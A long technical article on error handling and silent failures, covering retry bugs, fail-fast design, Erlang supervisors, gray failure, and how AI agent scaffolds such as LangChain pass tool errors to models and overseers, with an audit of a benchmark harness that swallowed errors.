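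Badly timed retries can spread a small fault. In 10 of the 70 cases the program did not wait between attempts, and in 13 it had no working limit on retries. Yuan and colleagues describe an example outside their sample, the 2011 Amazon Web Services outage that took down Reddit, Quora and about 70 other sites. After a configuration mistake, storage machines that could not find free space kept searching for it, and the extra traffic spread what had been a local problem.

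Many of these bugs caused crashes or obvious slowdowns instead of hiding an error. But a job that retries forever may just look slow, and its user may wait a long time before suspecting that it can never finish. The percentages cover only bug reports that contained the right keywords, so they don't measure what share of all retries go wrong.

### Failures that nobody reports

All three studies depend on issue trackers. A swallowed error appears in a tracker only if somebody notices its effects, reports them and convinces a developer that they are real. Probably nobody would have filed a ticket about the agent that reported 21,500 in orders instead of 27,500.

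We can learn especially little about quiet mistakes of this kind from the catastrophic failures. Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled, 44 gave users an incorrect result, but only one of those was catastrophic. The other 47 catastrophic failures involved crashes, hangs, lost data or severe slowness, which people are much more likely to notice. In the study of post-release defects, a handler that hid a bug completely would have made its file look less buggy, because nobody would have reported the bug.

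These studies also leave out errors that did no harm. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are skewed because they never saw the many errors that programs caught and handled correctly. Nobody can calculate from these studies how likely an ignored error is to do damage without knowing how many were ignored harmlessly.

One way around this is to cause errors deliberately. Stoica and colleagues built a tool called Wasabi that runs a program's existing tests, raises exceptions at points where the program should retry, and checks what happens. It also searches the source code for retry bugs, partly with the language model GPT-4. In eight systems it reported 191 problems, of which the researchers judged 109 real and 82 false alarms.

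In HDFS, Wasabi simulated a network error early in a file read. The handler tried to log the program's state, but some of the objects to be logged did not exist yet, so the handler crashed with a `NullPointerException` that replaced the network error. The original tests had never exposed the bug, and a developer who saw only the final exception would have started looking in the wrong place.

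## When is it right to catch every error and keep running?

A server that handles requests from thousands of users needs at least one catch-all handler. Without one, a bug that affects a single request can raise an exception that nothing catches, and the program stops for everyone. Programmers usually put the handler around the code that processes one request:

```python
for request in incoming_requests():
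    try:
        answer = process(request)
    except Exception as error:
        alert_engineer(request, error)
        answer = "Error: we could not complete this request."
    send(request.user, answer)
```

This handler is as broad as the one that lost the west region's orders, but here the user who sent the request gets an error message, an engineer gets the details, and the loop moves on to the next request.

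### Failing fast, with one handler at the top

A program fails fast if it stops immediately and visibly when something goes wrong. *Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) argues for this with the example of a web system that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. If the setting is missing, the code returns a default of 10. During an upgrade, a developer mistypes the setting's name. The system seems fine until customers start using it and run into slowdowns, which could take days to explain. If the code raised an exception instead, the message would name the missing setting and the file, and the developer would fix the typo in 30 seconds. These times are illustrative, but the default of 10 misleads people in the same way as the empty list in the orders example.

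Shore still thinks that software should never crash on a customer, and recommends one global handler to prevent it. In a program that works through a batch of commands, this handler catches any exception from a command, logs it, pages a system administrator and continues with the next command. If the batch fails to load, an outer handler ends the program, because there are no commands to run. Shore wants no other catch-all handlers, since they would keep exceptions from reaching the global one. Failing fast is therefore compatible with the server loop above.

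### Restarting crashed workers in Erlang

Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone switches, which have to keep running for years. Armstrong (2003), one of the language's designers, demonstrates its approach to errors with a small server that records where people are and looks them up on request. The server runs each request inside a catch-all. If the request raises an exception, the server does three things:

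1. It logs the exception.
2. It sends a crash message to the program that made the request, which raises an exception there too.
3. It continues with the data it had before the request.

Armstrong planted a bug that divides by zero whenever someone looks up "robert". That lookup fails with an error message, and the next one, for "joe", works normally. Because of the third step, a request either succeeds completely or leaves the server's data unchanged. The HBase handler that kept running after a failed region split lacked this step.

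Armstrong's advice for the code that does the actual work is "let it crash". Specifications often leave cases out. In one example, a function has to translate "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, and it receives "jump". Any number it returned would be a guess, so it should raise an exception and leave the recovery to another process. In Erlang that process is usually a supervisor, which starts other processes, watches them and restarts them when they crash. It can restart only the worker that failed or, if the workers depend on one another, all of them. Armstrong also wants an error log that survives a crash, so that there is always a record of why the system failed.

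Supervisors limit how often they restart workers. According to *Supervisor Behaviour*, in Erlang's official documentation, a supervisor by default allows one restart in five seconds. If a second is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all its workers and then itself, and the supervisor above it has to act. A fault that restarting can't fix therefore moves up through the levels until the whole application stops.

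Programmers can set the limits too high to be useful. A limit of ten restarts per second, for example, would let a worker crash ten times a second indefinitely and fill the log with reports. The documentation recommends leaving people enough time between restarts to notice the failures and fix them. It also warns that limits multiply across levels of supervisors, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a broken worker will restart 100 times before the application stops.

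### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, propose that internet services should have no normal shutdown. Components stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery code. Recovery code is hard to test because it normally runs only in rare emergencies, but in this design it runs at every start. Crashing can also be faster. In the paper's informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to reboot after a crash.

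When a component crashes, the components waiting for it receive an estimate of the recovery time and then resend their requests. A user may notice only a short delay. An early prototype that restarted small components in this way completed 78 percent more client requests during faults than a version without such restarts.

This hides many crashes from users, but Candea and Fox set strict conditions for it. Components must keep important data in separate stores that survive a crash, and every call between components needs a time limit. Each request must also include how long it remains valid and whether it is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as once.

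Looking up a flight is idempotent, but booking a seat usually isn't. If a booking service crashes before it replies, the caller can't tell whether the booking went through, and a second request may buy a second seat. For such operations, Candea and Fox propose that the system undo the first attempt, compensate for it or tolerate the inconsistency. When no component can safely resend a request, the failure passes up the chain, to the user if necessary. Their design doesn't handle components that return wrong data. Those require other safeguards, such as running three copies and comparing the results.

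### Failure-oblivious computing

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when C programs ignore a serious error: writing past the end of a buffer, a block of memory reserved for some data. In ordinary C, such a write can overwrite other data, and attackers use this to take control of a machine. The researchers built a compiler that adds checks to memory accesses. The compiled program discards invalid writes, makes up values for invalid reads, and keeps running.

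The made-up values run through the small integers, with zero and one appearing most often. They need to vary because the file manager Midnight Commander sometimes searches past the end of a buffer for a "/" character, and it would search forever if the values never included "/".

The researchers took five programs with known memory errors: the web server Apache, the mail transfer program Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and Midnight Commander. They compiled each with a standard compiler, with one that makes the program stop at the first memory error, and with their own.

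The standard versions corrupted their own memory, and most of them crashed. The versions that stopped at the first error were safe but sometimes unusable. One message with an unusual sender field made Pine exit at startup, so its user couldn't read any mail. Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for messages, so it couldn't run at all.

The failure-oblivious versions kept working in every test. All versions of Apache kept serving pages because Apache can replace a crashed process. During a stream of attacks, however, the failure-oblivious version served legitimate requests about 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped on errors. The researchers also ran their project's website on the failure-oblivious version for nine months and observed nothing abnormal.

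These programs kept working because the errors soon stopped affecting the computation. Mutt, for example, cut off a folder name that was too long for its buffer and asked the mail server for the shortened name. The server replied that no such folder existed, which Mutt already had code to handle, and the user could still open other folders. Rinard and colleagues say that such programs have short error propagation distances. They expect the method to suit numerical programs less well, because a single wrong value can affect most of the computation. Adding up orders is a small computation of this kind, since a made-up zero is included directly in the total.

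The researchers tested five programs with errors chosen in advance, so their results can't show how often made-up values would do harm elsewhere. Their compiler can log memory errors, but this is optional. They acknowledge that hiding errors is one of their main goals, and that it weakens the incentive to fix the errors. They also warn of a bystander effect, in which developers take less care because they expect the recovery mechanism to make up for their mistakes.

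### Why a masked fault still needs a report

Restarts, retries and made-up values can all mask a fault, hiding its effects from the system's users. In dependability theory, the study of how systems can deliver service that people can justifiably trust, masking is acceptable only if the system still detects and reports the fault so that somebody can repair it. Otherwise the system uses up its spare capacity without anyone noticing.

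Suppose a service keeps three copies of its data on separate disks and can run on any one of them. Each disk has a 5 percent chance of failing in any month, independently of the others. If a technician replaces failed disks at the end of every month, the chance of losing all three copies within a year is about 0.15 percent. If nobody learns of the failures, it is 9.7 percent. (These numbers are invented.) In both cases, the service works normally for users until the last disk fails.

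Retries work similarly, with extra attempts in place of extra disks. Suppose that each attempt to call a tool fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the scaffold makes up to three attempts. The call fails visibly only if all three fail, which has probability *p*³. The scaffold always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability *p* and a third with probability *p*², so the mean number of attempts is 1 + *p* + *p*².

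| Attempts that fail | Calls that fail visibly | Mean attempts per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |

If the share of attempts that fail rises from 1 to 30 percent, an operator who counts only the calls that fail after all retries will still see a 97 percent success rate. An alarm set at a 1 percent call failure rate would not go off until about 22 percent of attempts were failing. Recording the number of attempts gives a much earlier warning and takes almost no extra work.

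Once visible failures reach 2.7 percent, retries offer much less protection against further increases in the underlying failure rate. A rise in the underlying rate from 1 to 11 percent adds only 0.13 percentage points to visible failures, but a rise from 30 to 40 percent adds 3.7 points.

Real failures often aren't independent. If a password has expired, all three attempts will fail for the same reason. If every failure were like this, a 30 percent failure rate would mean that 30 percent of calls failed visibly, and the scaffold would make an average of 1.6 attempts per call without rescuing any. If instead the tool's server were down for 10 percent of calls, and independent failures among the rest brought the overall rate to 30 percent, about 11 percent of calls would fail visibly, four times as many as in the table. Retries prevent fewer failures when the attempts share a cause, so they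 also hide fewer.

Candea and Fox limit the number of retries and spread them out over time to avoid overloading a recovering component. In a message to Erlang programmers about his thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003), Armstrong notes that replication protects against hardware errors but doesn't help with faulty software, because every copy contains the same bug.

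In a program with several layers, each layer's programmer may add retries without knowing about retries in the other layers. With three attempts at each of three layers, the lowest layer can make 27 attempts before the user learns of a problem. *Fail Fast, Fail Often*, a blog post from the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, argues against hiding failures this way. It recommends that each layer define clearly how it can fail and then fail as often as necessary.

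### Gray failure

A system's monitor can miss faults that affect its users. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such cases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type of incident, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost its network connection because of a fault such as a driver bug. The monitor relied on regular signals from the machine, called heartbeats, which traveled by an internal route that still worked. Azure therefore treated the machine as healthy and did nothing until the customer complained.

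The researchers call this a gray failure. They define it as a case where at least one user of a system (a person or another program) observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability.

| | Users see no problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor shows a healthy system** | The system works, or has a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
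| **The monitor shows a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, and repair can begin |

Restarting can make a gray failure worse. One Azure storage server was running out of space, but because of a bug, the program that decides where to store data did not detect this and kept sending data until the server crashed. The server restarted, appeared healthy, received more data and crashed again. Azure eventually took it out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers. Some of them then failed in the same way, and the failures spread through the system.

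Spare parts can also do harm if they fail only partly. A network sends data around a switch that has crashed, but usually not around one that silently drops some of the data. Suppose a request must contact *m* servers and each contact passes through one of *n* central switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With four switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7 percent, so one bad switch can delay almost every request. Adding more switches makes it more likely that at least one is bad.

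Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures often begin with small faults that the system suppresses, then affect users, and finally bring the system down, which is when the monitor detects them. They recommend measuring something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers. Gray failure was still a problem for Azure seven years later, when Li and Huang presented further case studies at a conference in *Gray Failure* (2024).

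A monitor that counts uncaught exceptions would show nothing wrong in the orders example. If the manager of the west region noticed the missing 6,000, the error would be a gray failure. If nobody noticed, it would belong in the table's top left cell with working systems, because the definition depends on what users observe. A silent default can therefore be harder to detect than the Azure failures, where customers knew that their machines had lost the network.

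### A test for broad handlers

Advocates of failing fast and advocates of keeping systems running agree on a good deal, and their conditions together suggest that a broad handler is sound when it sits at a boundary, restores a known state and leaves a report that somebody reads. A boundary is a place where one piece of work can fail without damaging the next, such as the edge of a request or a process.

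The server loop at the start of this section passes if a failed request leaves no shared data half-changed. The HBase handler wrote a report but didn't restore a known state. The handler in the orders example sits at a reasonable boundary and damages no stored data, but it leaves no report. Failure-oblivious programs protect their data well, but they pass only if someone turns on the error log and reads it.

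In an agent loop, the tool call is a good place to catch every error, because the scaffold can turn any exception into an error result, whatever its cause.

Armstrong's server can go back to a known state because it still has a copy of its old data. Whether a scaffold can do the same depends on the tool. A failed search changes nothing, so the model can safely try again. But a tool that sends emails or edits files may have done some or all of its work before the exception occurred, and the scaffold can't take back an email.

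The conversation is part of the agent's state too, so a made-up result from an early call can influence everything the agent does afterwards. In Rinard and colleagues' terms, agents can have long error propagation distances, which makes silent defaults a poor fit for them.

Error reporting is the most doubtful part. Armstrong's server reports each error both to the program that made the request and to a log for the people who maintain the system. A scaffold that returns an explicit error to the model lets it try another route. But if that route works, the workaround may hide the fault. The model usually can't repair the west region's server or renew an expired password, so the people who can do so still need to know about the failure.

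## What do agent scaffolds do when a tool call fails?

Suppose the developer of the orders agent deletes the faulty handler and gives `fetch_orders` to an agent framework, a library of ready-made scaffold parts. The west server still doesn't reply, so the tool still raises a `TimeoutError`. Depending on the framework, the programming language and the settings, the exception may stop the run or reach the model as a message, sometimes after a few retries. None of the defaults described below turns it into an empty list.

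### LangGraph's default in Python

LangGraph is a library from the company LangChain for building agents out of connected steps, or nodes. Its `ToolNode` runs the tools a model requests, and LangChain's ready-made agent uses it internally. According to LangChain's Python reference page, *ToolNode*, the node by default sends the model a message describing the error if the model supplied invalid arguments, but re-raises any exception the tool raised while running.

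The timeout happened inside the tool, so `ToolNode` doesn't catch the exception, and the run stops unless other code catches it. If the run stops, the model gets no result for the west region and can't report a total for the other two.

A developer can change this with a setting named `handle_tool_errors`:

| Value of `handle_tool_errors` | What happens to the west server's timeout |
|---|---|
| Not set | The run stops |
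| `True` | The model receives a standard error message with the exception's details |
| A piece of text | The model receives that text, whatever the exception was |
| One or more exception types | The model receives the standard message if the type matches, and otherwise the run stops |
| A function | The model receives whatever the function returns, if the function accepts this type of exception |
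| `False` | The run stops, as it also would for invalid arguments |

Returning a fixed error message looks like the worst choice for most agents. The model would get the same text after a timeout, an expired password or a misspelled variable name, so it would have no basis for deciding whether to retry or give up.

### Why descriptions of the default disagree

Older documentation pages list a different default. Tessl, which hosts documentation for software packages, still has an earlier Python signature in which `handle_tool_errors` defaults to `True`. Under that default, the timeout would have gone to the model.

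The change came with the first pre-release of LangChain 1.0. In the release notes, LangChain distinguishes an invocation failure, where the model's arguments are missing or have the wrong type, from an execution failure, where the tool fails because of a developer's error, a network fault or something else. The agent still asks the model to correct its arguments and retry after an invocation failure, but after an execution failure it now raises the exception. LangChain says this "helps to avoid looping". A model that keeps calling a tool with an expired password, for example, will never succeed, and each attempt takes time and costs money.

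The code also moved between packages. Developers following the pre-release notes imported `ToolNode` from LangChain instead of LangGraph. According to a later LangChain changelog, the company moved its improvements back to LangGraph. A developer who looked up the default during this period could easily have read about the wrong version.

Each tool also has its own setting with a similar name, `handle_tool_error` (singular), which applies only to `ToolException`, an exception type that LangChain provides for tool authors. According to LangChain's *ToolException*, this exception lets tools "signal errors without stopping the agent". But the setting is `False` by default, according to the reference entry LangChain's *handle_tool_error*, so a tool author who raises a `ToolException` and changes no settings will stop the agent.

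The current Python default clearly helps overseers, because a run that stops is hard to miss. But a job that has worked through 40 regions will also stop if the 41st server is slow, and the developer may respond by setting `handle_tool_errors=True` for everything.

### The JavaScript version behaves differently

In version 1.5.0 of LangChain's agent software for JavaScript, the default error handler deals with invalid arguments first and turns every other tool error into a message for the model. A comment in the source code wrongly describes this default as matching Python's, with the agent raising every error again except those caused by invalid arguments. Anyone who relies on the comment will expect a timeout to stop the run, but by default it won't.

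For the west region, the model would receive "Error: no reply from the west server" and then "Please fix your mistakes." That request makes sense if the model misspelled an argument. Here the model made no mistake, and if it followed the request literally, it might change a correct region name.

The message also lacks an error status. The same file sets `status: "error"` when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, but not when a tool fails. The model can still detect the failure from the text, but a dashboard that counted failed calls by the status field would miss it.

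Wrapping tool calls in middleware reverses the default. Middleware is code that a developer inserts around a step of the agent, and even middleware that only times tool calls has this effect. Any exception that the middleware doesn't catch then stops the run, including one caused by an invalid argument. The developer can prevent this by setting `handleToolErrors` to `true`, but supplying a custom function has no effect here.

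*Allow graceful handling of "Tool not found" errors in LangGraph ToolNode*, a post on LangChain's forum, reports that a model tried to use the command "npm run lint" as a tool. The run crashed before the developer's middleware could handle the error. When a model requests a missing tool, version 1.5.0 sends it a list of the tools that do exist.

LangGraph can pause a run for human input by raising an interrupt, and its JavaScript code re-raises interrupts even if the developer has set `ToolNode` to catch everything. Otherwise, the catch-all handler would turn a request for human input into a message to the model. The code also re-raises an exception if the caller has canceled the run, so the model doesn't treat the cancellation as another error to work around.

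### LangChain's retry and error middleware

LangChain offers Python middleware that retries failed tool calls. By default, it retries twice, waiting about one second before the first retry and two before the second. It varies each wait randomly by up to 25 percent so that many agents don't all retry an overloaded server at the same moment. If the first two attempts time out and the third succeeds, the model receives the result with no sign of the earlier timeouts.

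If all three attempts fail, the `on_failure` setting determines what happens next. The default, `"continue"`, sends the error details to the model, while `"error"` raises the exception and stops the run. LangChain's JavaScript version also continues by default. With this default, adding the retry middleware in Python means that a timeout that would have stopped the run is instead reported to the model once the retries run out.

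The middleware covers all tools unless the developer lists particular ones, and it retries any exception that LangChain hasn't classified. By that description, it would run a tool with a misspelled variable name three times and fail each time. It would also repeat a call that sends an email, so a developer with such tools needs to give it a list that leaves them out.

LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* describes a more selective alternative. The developer writes a function that receives each exception raised by a running tool. If the function returns some text, the model receives it in a message marked as an error. If it returns nothing, the exception stops the run. For the orders agent, the function could look like this:

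```python
def on_error(exc, request):
    if isinstance(exc, TimeoutError):
        return f"{request.tool_call['name']} failed with a TimeoutError"
```

The handler in the original example treated a server timeout and a misspelled variable name alike. Now, if the west server times out, the model receives a message that `fetch_orders` failed and can try again. But if a colleague misspells `orders`, Python raises a `NameError` and the run stops where a programmer will see it.

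This is a good default for forgetful programmers because leaving out a return value lets the error through, whereas the same omission in an ordinary Python handler can easily swallow it.

LangChain made the middleware selective for privacy. An exception's message can contain internal details, and an agent that forwards every exception may reveal them to the model or the end user. LangChain advises developers to name the exception's type and leave out the message. The model in the orders example would lose little information, because it requested the west region itself. But if a tool contacts five servers in one call, "failed with a TimeoutError" doesn't identify which one is down.

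The two kinds of middleware can work together if the developer places the retry middleware inside the error middleware and sets `on_failure` to `"error"`. With the default setting, the retry middleware converts the exception into a message itself, so the developer's function never runs.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, surveyed the documentation and source code of agent software in October 2026. They describe three other approaches to a failed call:

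- The OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, turns a tool's exception into a message to the model. A function produces the message, and the developer can configure it.
- Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a plugin called Reflect-and-Retry. It retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for reflecting on the failure.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets its user attach a hook to failed tool calls. A hook is the user's own code, which runs at a set point in the agent's work, and this one can add information to what the model reads.

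In the orders example, OpenAI's library would send the model a message about the timeout and let it choose the next step. Google's plugin also involves the model, while LangChain's retry middleware repeats the same call without reporting the failure to the model. This difference matters most when the arguments are wrong, because an identical call will fail again. With Claude Code, a user who knows that the west server is down until noon could write a hook that gives the model this information.

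Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers. Designers have chosen the defaults by judgment, and LangChain has since reversed its own default.

The survey also covered inference engines, which run the model, and gateways, which relay a scaffold's requests to it. The engines that Woo and colleagues examined (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama) do not rewrite or annotate failed tool results, and neither do the gateways LiteLLM and Gravitee. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore can intercept tool traffic, but its documented uses are transformation and security. If a scaffold replaces a timeout error with an empty list, this software will pass the empty list to the model.

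### How protocols mark an error

A tool may run on a different machine from the scaffold, so the two need an agreed way to report failure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses a message format in which a reply contains either a `result` or an `error`. If the tool ran and hit a timeout, the reply is a result with a flag:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
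                         "text": "no reply from the west server"}],
            "isError": true}}
```

If the request itself was faulty, there is no result at all:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Invalid params"}}
```

In MCP, a tool result flagged as an error is meant for the model, and a protocol error is meant for the host application. LangChain divides errors in a similar way but treats some of them differently. For example, a timeout inside a tool is an execution failure, which MCP directs to the model but LangChain's Python default keeps from it.

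Anthropic's `is_error` field similarly marks a failed tool call at the next step, when the scaffold sends the tool's result to a Claude model. A scaffold that connects MCP tools to Claude has to copy MCP's error flag into this field. If it copies only the text, the model can detect the failure only from the wording.

Woo and colleagues built an inference engine that looks for failed tool results. The engine first checks for explicit flags, then applies rules written for known agents, and finally looks for standard error prefixes at the start of the text. It can't just search for the word "error", because a successful search through a log file may return hundreds of lines that contain it.

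### The case for telling the model

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, give the usual reason for catching tool errors. Their harness returns errors to the model as observations, just as it returns ordinary results, so that "a failed action never crashes the loop" and the model can recover. A coding agent constantly runs commands that may fail, such as opening files that don't exist or running tests to see them fail. If every failure ended the run, the agent would rarely finish a task.

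The study doesn't measure how much this helps, because Fan and colleagues kept the error handling the same in all 176 combinations of models, tasks and harness features they compared. Their comparisons concern planning, choosing tools and managing long conversations.

Their harness handles looping differently from LangChain's. When the model repeats the same call with the same arguments too many times in a row, the harness sends it a one-time reminder. If the model acts on the reminder, the agent can continue after an execution failure instead of repeating the failed call until the budget runs out. LangChain's solution doesn't depend on the model's response, but it doesn't let the agent recover.

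An agent can recover from some tool errors but not others. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by what the model should do next. After a temporary fault such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required piece of text is empty, the model should supply the text and call again. If a service refuses access, the model should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

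This classification exposes a weakness in LangChain's current Python default, which relies on where an error occurs, although that is only a rough guide to who can correct it. If the tool detects the empty text only once it is running and raises an exception, `ToolNode` would treat that as an execution failure and stop the run, even though the model could have fixed the problem in its next step.

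When a tool call fails because the request was refused, sending the error to the model is useful only if the model then tells the user.

Woo and colleagues also warn that a timed-out operation may have succeeded, like the seat booking whose reply never came. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) observed this in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. In one mode, Crewroom reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running, completed its work and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds.

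### How common is this design?

No study counts how many scaffolds send tool errors to the model. The closest is *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Seven are built mainly around a simple loop of reasoning, tool call and observation, and nine of the 13 let the model choose its tools throughout.

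This kind of loop needs an observation after every call, even a failed one. But error handling isn't one of the 12 features Rombaut compared, so the figure of seven is only the number of agents that need such an observation.

The other agents handle failures in different ways. Agentless runs a fixed series of separate scripts with no feedback between stages. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call, but the scaffold checks the model's edits and runs the tests. If either step fails, it sends the output to the model for another try, up to a set limit. mini-swe-agent uses special exceptions for ordinary control messages, so an exception there doesn't always mean that something broke.

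Rombaut's sample leaves out Claude Code and other agents whose source code isn't public, as well as general-purpose frameworks. Like the coding agents, the OpenAI, LangChain and Google examples all provide a way to send errors to the model. They differ in whether they do this by default and which errors they send.

### What reaches a person

A scaffold that sends the timeout to the model hasn't swallowed the error, but it has stopped the exception from propagating up the call stack. The code that would otherwise have stopped the program or alerted an operator therefore never receives it.

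A scaffold can even log a failed tool call as a success. GitLab's issue *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes an example in the company's agent software, a tool that creates merge requests (proposed code changes). If the server refuses the request, the tool catches the exception and returns the error as ordinary text. The model can read the error, but no exception reaches the surrounding code, so that code logs the call as a success and sends a success event to the user interface. A later check searches the text for known error patterns and finds none. The issue lists several other tools with the same fault, including one that creates branches.

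Joshi warns of a similar case, in which a harness handles an error locally and stores the turn as completed, "so the history looks healthy". Joshi proposes that every tool call a person saw start must later appear to that person as finished, failed or not run. The harness Crewroom passed its tests for this rule. Overall, it met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and failed 14, with five untested. These results are a self-assessment of a single harness, but few developers have published one.

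Operators who want to be told about failures have to set that up themselves. In *Best practices for catching and handling exceptions in LangGraph*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer with an agent in production asked how to notify users when a tool failed and keep developers informed. The developer had been adding each error to a variable by hand and found this "a bit hacky". The reply suggested turning tool errors into messages, raising exceptions for the calling code to catch, or continuing to use the variable.

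The table shows what each scaffold does with an exception such as the west server's timeout. The entries apply when the trace contains only the messages between scaffold and model and the developer has added no alerts. "Not directly" means that an overseer has to read the trace or rely on the model to mention the failure.

| Scaffold | Default after an exception in a tool | Does the model receive it? | Does the trace? | Does the overseer? |
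|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `ToolNode`, Python | Raises it again | No | No, the call has no result | Yes, if nothing further out catches it |
| The same with retry middleware | Retries twice, then continues | Only if every attempt fails | Only if every attempt fails | Not directly |
| The same with error middleware | The developer's function decides | If the function returns text | If the function returns text | If the function returns nothing and the run stops |
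| LangChain JavaScript 1.5.0 | Sends it to the model | Yes | Yes, but without an error status | Not directly |
| The same with middleware around tool calls | Raises it again unless the middleware catches it | No | No, the call has no result | Yes, if nothing further out catches it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Sends a message to the model | Yes, as worded by the function | Yes, in the same words | Not directly |
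| Google ADK with Reflect-and-Retry | Retries up to three times with guidance | Yes, with the guidance | Yes, with the guidance | Not directly |
| Claude Code with a hook for failed calls | Runs the hook, which can add context | Yes, with the hook's context | Yes, with the hook's context | Depends on the interface and the hook |
| Fan and colleagues' harness | Returns it as an observation | Yes | Yes | Not directly |

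In these libraries, an exception goes straight to a person only if it stops the run, and then the model can't recover from it. A developer who wants the model to recover and a person to be told directly has to add a second channel, such as an alert to the operator when the scaffold sends the error to the model.

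## Where do errors get lost inside a scaffold?

An error may pass through a tool, a server, a client library and the agent loop on its way to the model, and code at any of these points can drop it, regardless of the framework's default. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) read one scaffold's error-handling code file by file to find such points.

Khurdi built AgentRelBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents damage a simulated company's database. It runs on an existing harness called EnterpriseOps-Gym and gives models office tasks such as reassigning support cases. After finding two pieces of code in the harness that hid errors, Khurdi audited the rest for others.

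### An audit of 76 error-handling sites

The audit covered every exception handler, retry, timeout, early return and default value in 22 files. Khurdi found 76 such sites, 40 in the harness and 36 in the benchmark's own code, and classified them by where an error would become visible.

| Where the error becomes visible | Sites |
|---|---|
| In the saved records, or as an exception | 41 |
| Nowhere, unless someone reads the source code | 24 |
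| In the saved records, but not to the model | 3 |
| To the model, as an error | 0 |
| Not classified (trivial defaults) | 8 |

Khurdi calls this code "overwhelmingly loud by construction", but that is an overstatement when only 41 of the 76 sites are loud. The count of zero means that this harness has no way of showing the model a failed call as an error. It doesn't mean that 76 tool errors failed to reach the model, because many of the sites deal with other things, such as configuration settings and database exports.

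The 27 silent sites had 29 possible effects between them. Khurdi judged 11 harmless. Five could hide a failed tool call from the model, eight could hide or misreport how a run had ended, and five could distort the runs themselves or the record of the database. Khurdi fixed two of the sites in these last two groups and concluded that other checks or the experiment's design contained nearly all the rest.

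One of the two that needed fixing was a retry, which restarted the whole run if anything went wrong, for up to five attempts in total, and kept only the last one. If 20 percent of runs ended in an error, independently of one another, only 0.2⁵ of the results, or about 0.03 percent, would contain an error, and an evaluator would conclude that the agent almost never breaks down. Khurdi limited the harness to one attempt.

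The audit also found a place in the code where an infrastructure fault could have looked like a weak model. If the harness had failed to fetch the list of tools, the agent would have run without any, and the benchmark would have recorded that the agent stalled. Khurdi added a check that the list isn't empty.

A separate test of the harness showed that data can also be lost without an exception. The harness added a 100-row limit, without warning, to any database query that didn't set its own. One of the two databases held 10,633 rows in 18 tables, so an export without an explicit limit could have missed most of the data.

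### How a failed call becomes an empty object

The same harness hid failed tool calls from the model. This simplified version applies its method to the orders example:

```python
def call_tool(region):
    try:
        return {"result": fetch_orders(region)}
    except Exception as error:
        return {"error": str(error)}

payload = call_tool("west")
trace.append(payload)                      # saves the error
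observation = payload.get("result", {})    # loses the error
```

1. The west server doesn't reply, so `fetch_orders` raises a `TimeoutError`.
2. `call_tool` catches the exception and returns a record that has an `error` field but no `result` field.
3. The scaffold saves the whole record in the trace.
4. The scaffold looks up `result`. Python's `get` returns its second argument when a field is missing, which here is an empty object, `{}`.
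5. The model receives `{}` and carries on.

The catch-all handler in this code correctly reports the error to the code that called it. The error disappears in the lookup on the last line, which contains no handler. A search for broad or empty handlers would therefore flag the harmless `except Exception` and miss the lookup. If the programmer had written `payload["result"]` instead, Python would have raised a `KeyError`, which would have shown that something failed, although it would have named the missing field instead of the timeout.

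In Khurdi's benchmark, the model receives an empty object when a tool call takes longer than 30 seconds or when the agent tries to send a notification to the account it is using. In the second case, the server returns an explicit error, but the error doesn't reach the model. A tool that sends messages may return little even when it works, so a model could easily interpret the empty object as a successful delivery.

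The harness saves the full error twice, so the records give a reader more information about the error than the model received. By contrast, the trace in the original orders example held only the empty list.

### Why the benchmark's results were still sound

Khurdi concluded that the swallowed tool errors did not affect the benchmark's measurements, because no measurement depends on what the model saw. The benchmark measures damage by comparing the database before and after the run, checks success with database queries, and uses the saved error to determine how the run ended. If an agent receives an empty object and then deletes the wrong record, the comparison still shows the deletion.

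This argument covers what happened in each run, but not why. Khurdi acknowledges that an agent whose tool failed was acting on an empty result. With a proper error message, it might have stopped, or it might have retried and done more damage. The damage rates therefore apply to these models in this harness and could differ in another. Hidden errors would affect a benchmark more if it graded agents on their final messages, since a model can't mention an error it never received.

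### Tools that catch their own errors

In the GitLab case, the model received the error, but the software around it recorded a success. The tool that creates merge requests ends with a handler like this:

```python
except Exception as e:
    return json.dumps({"error": str(e)})
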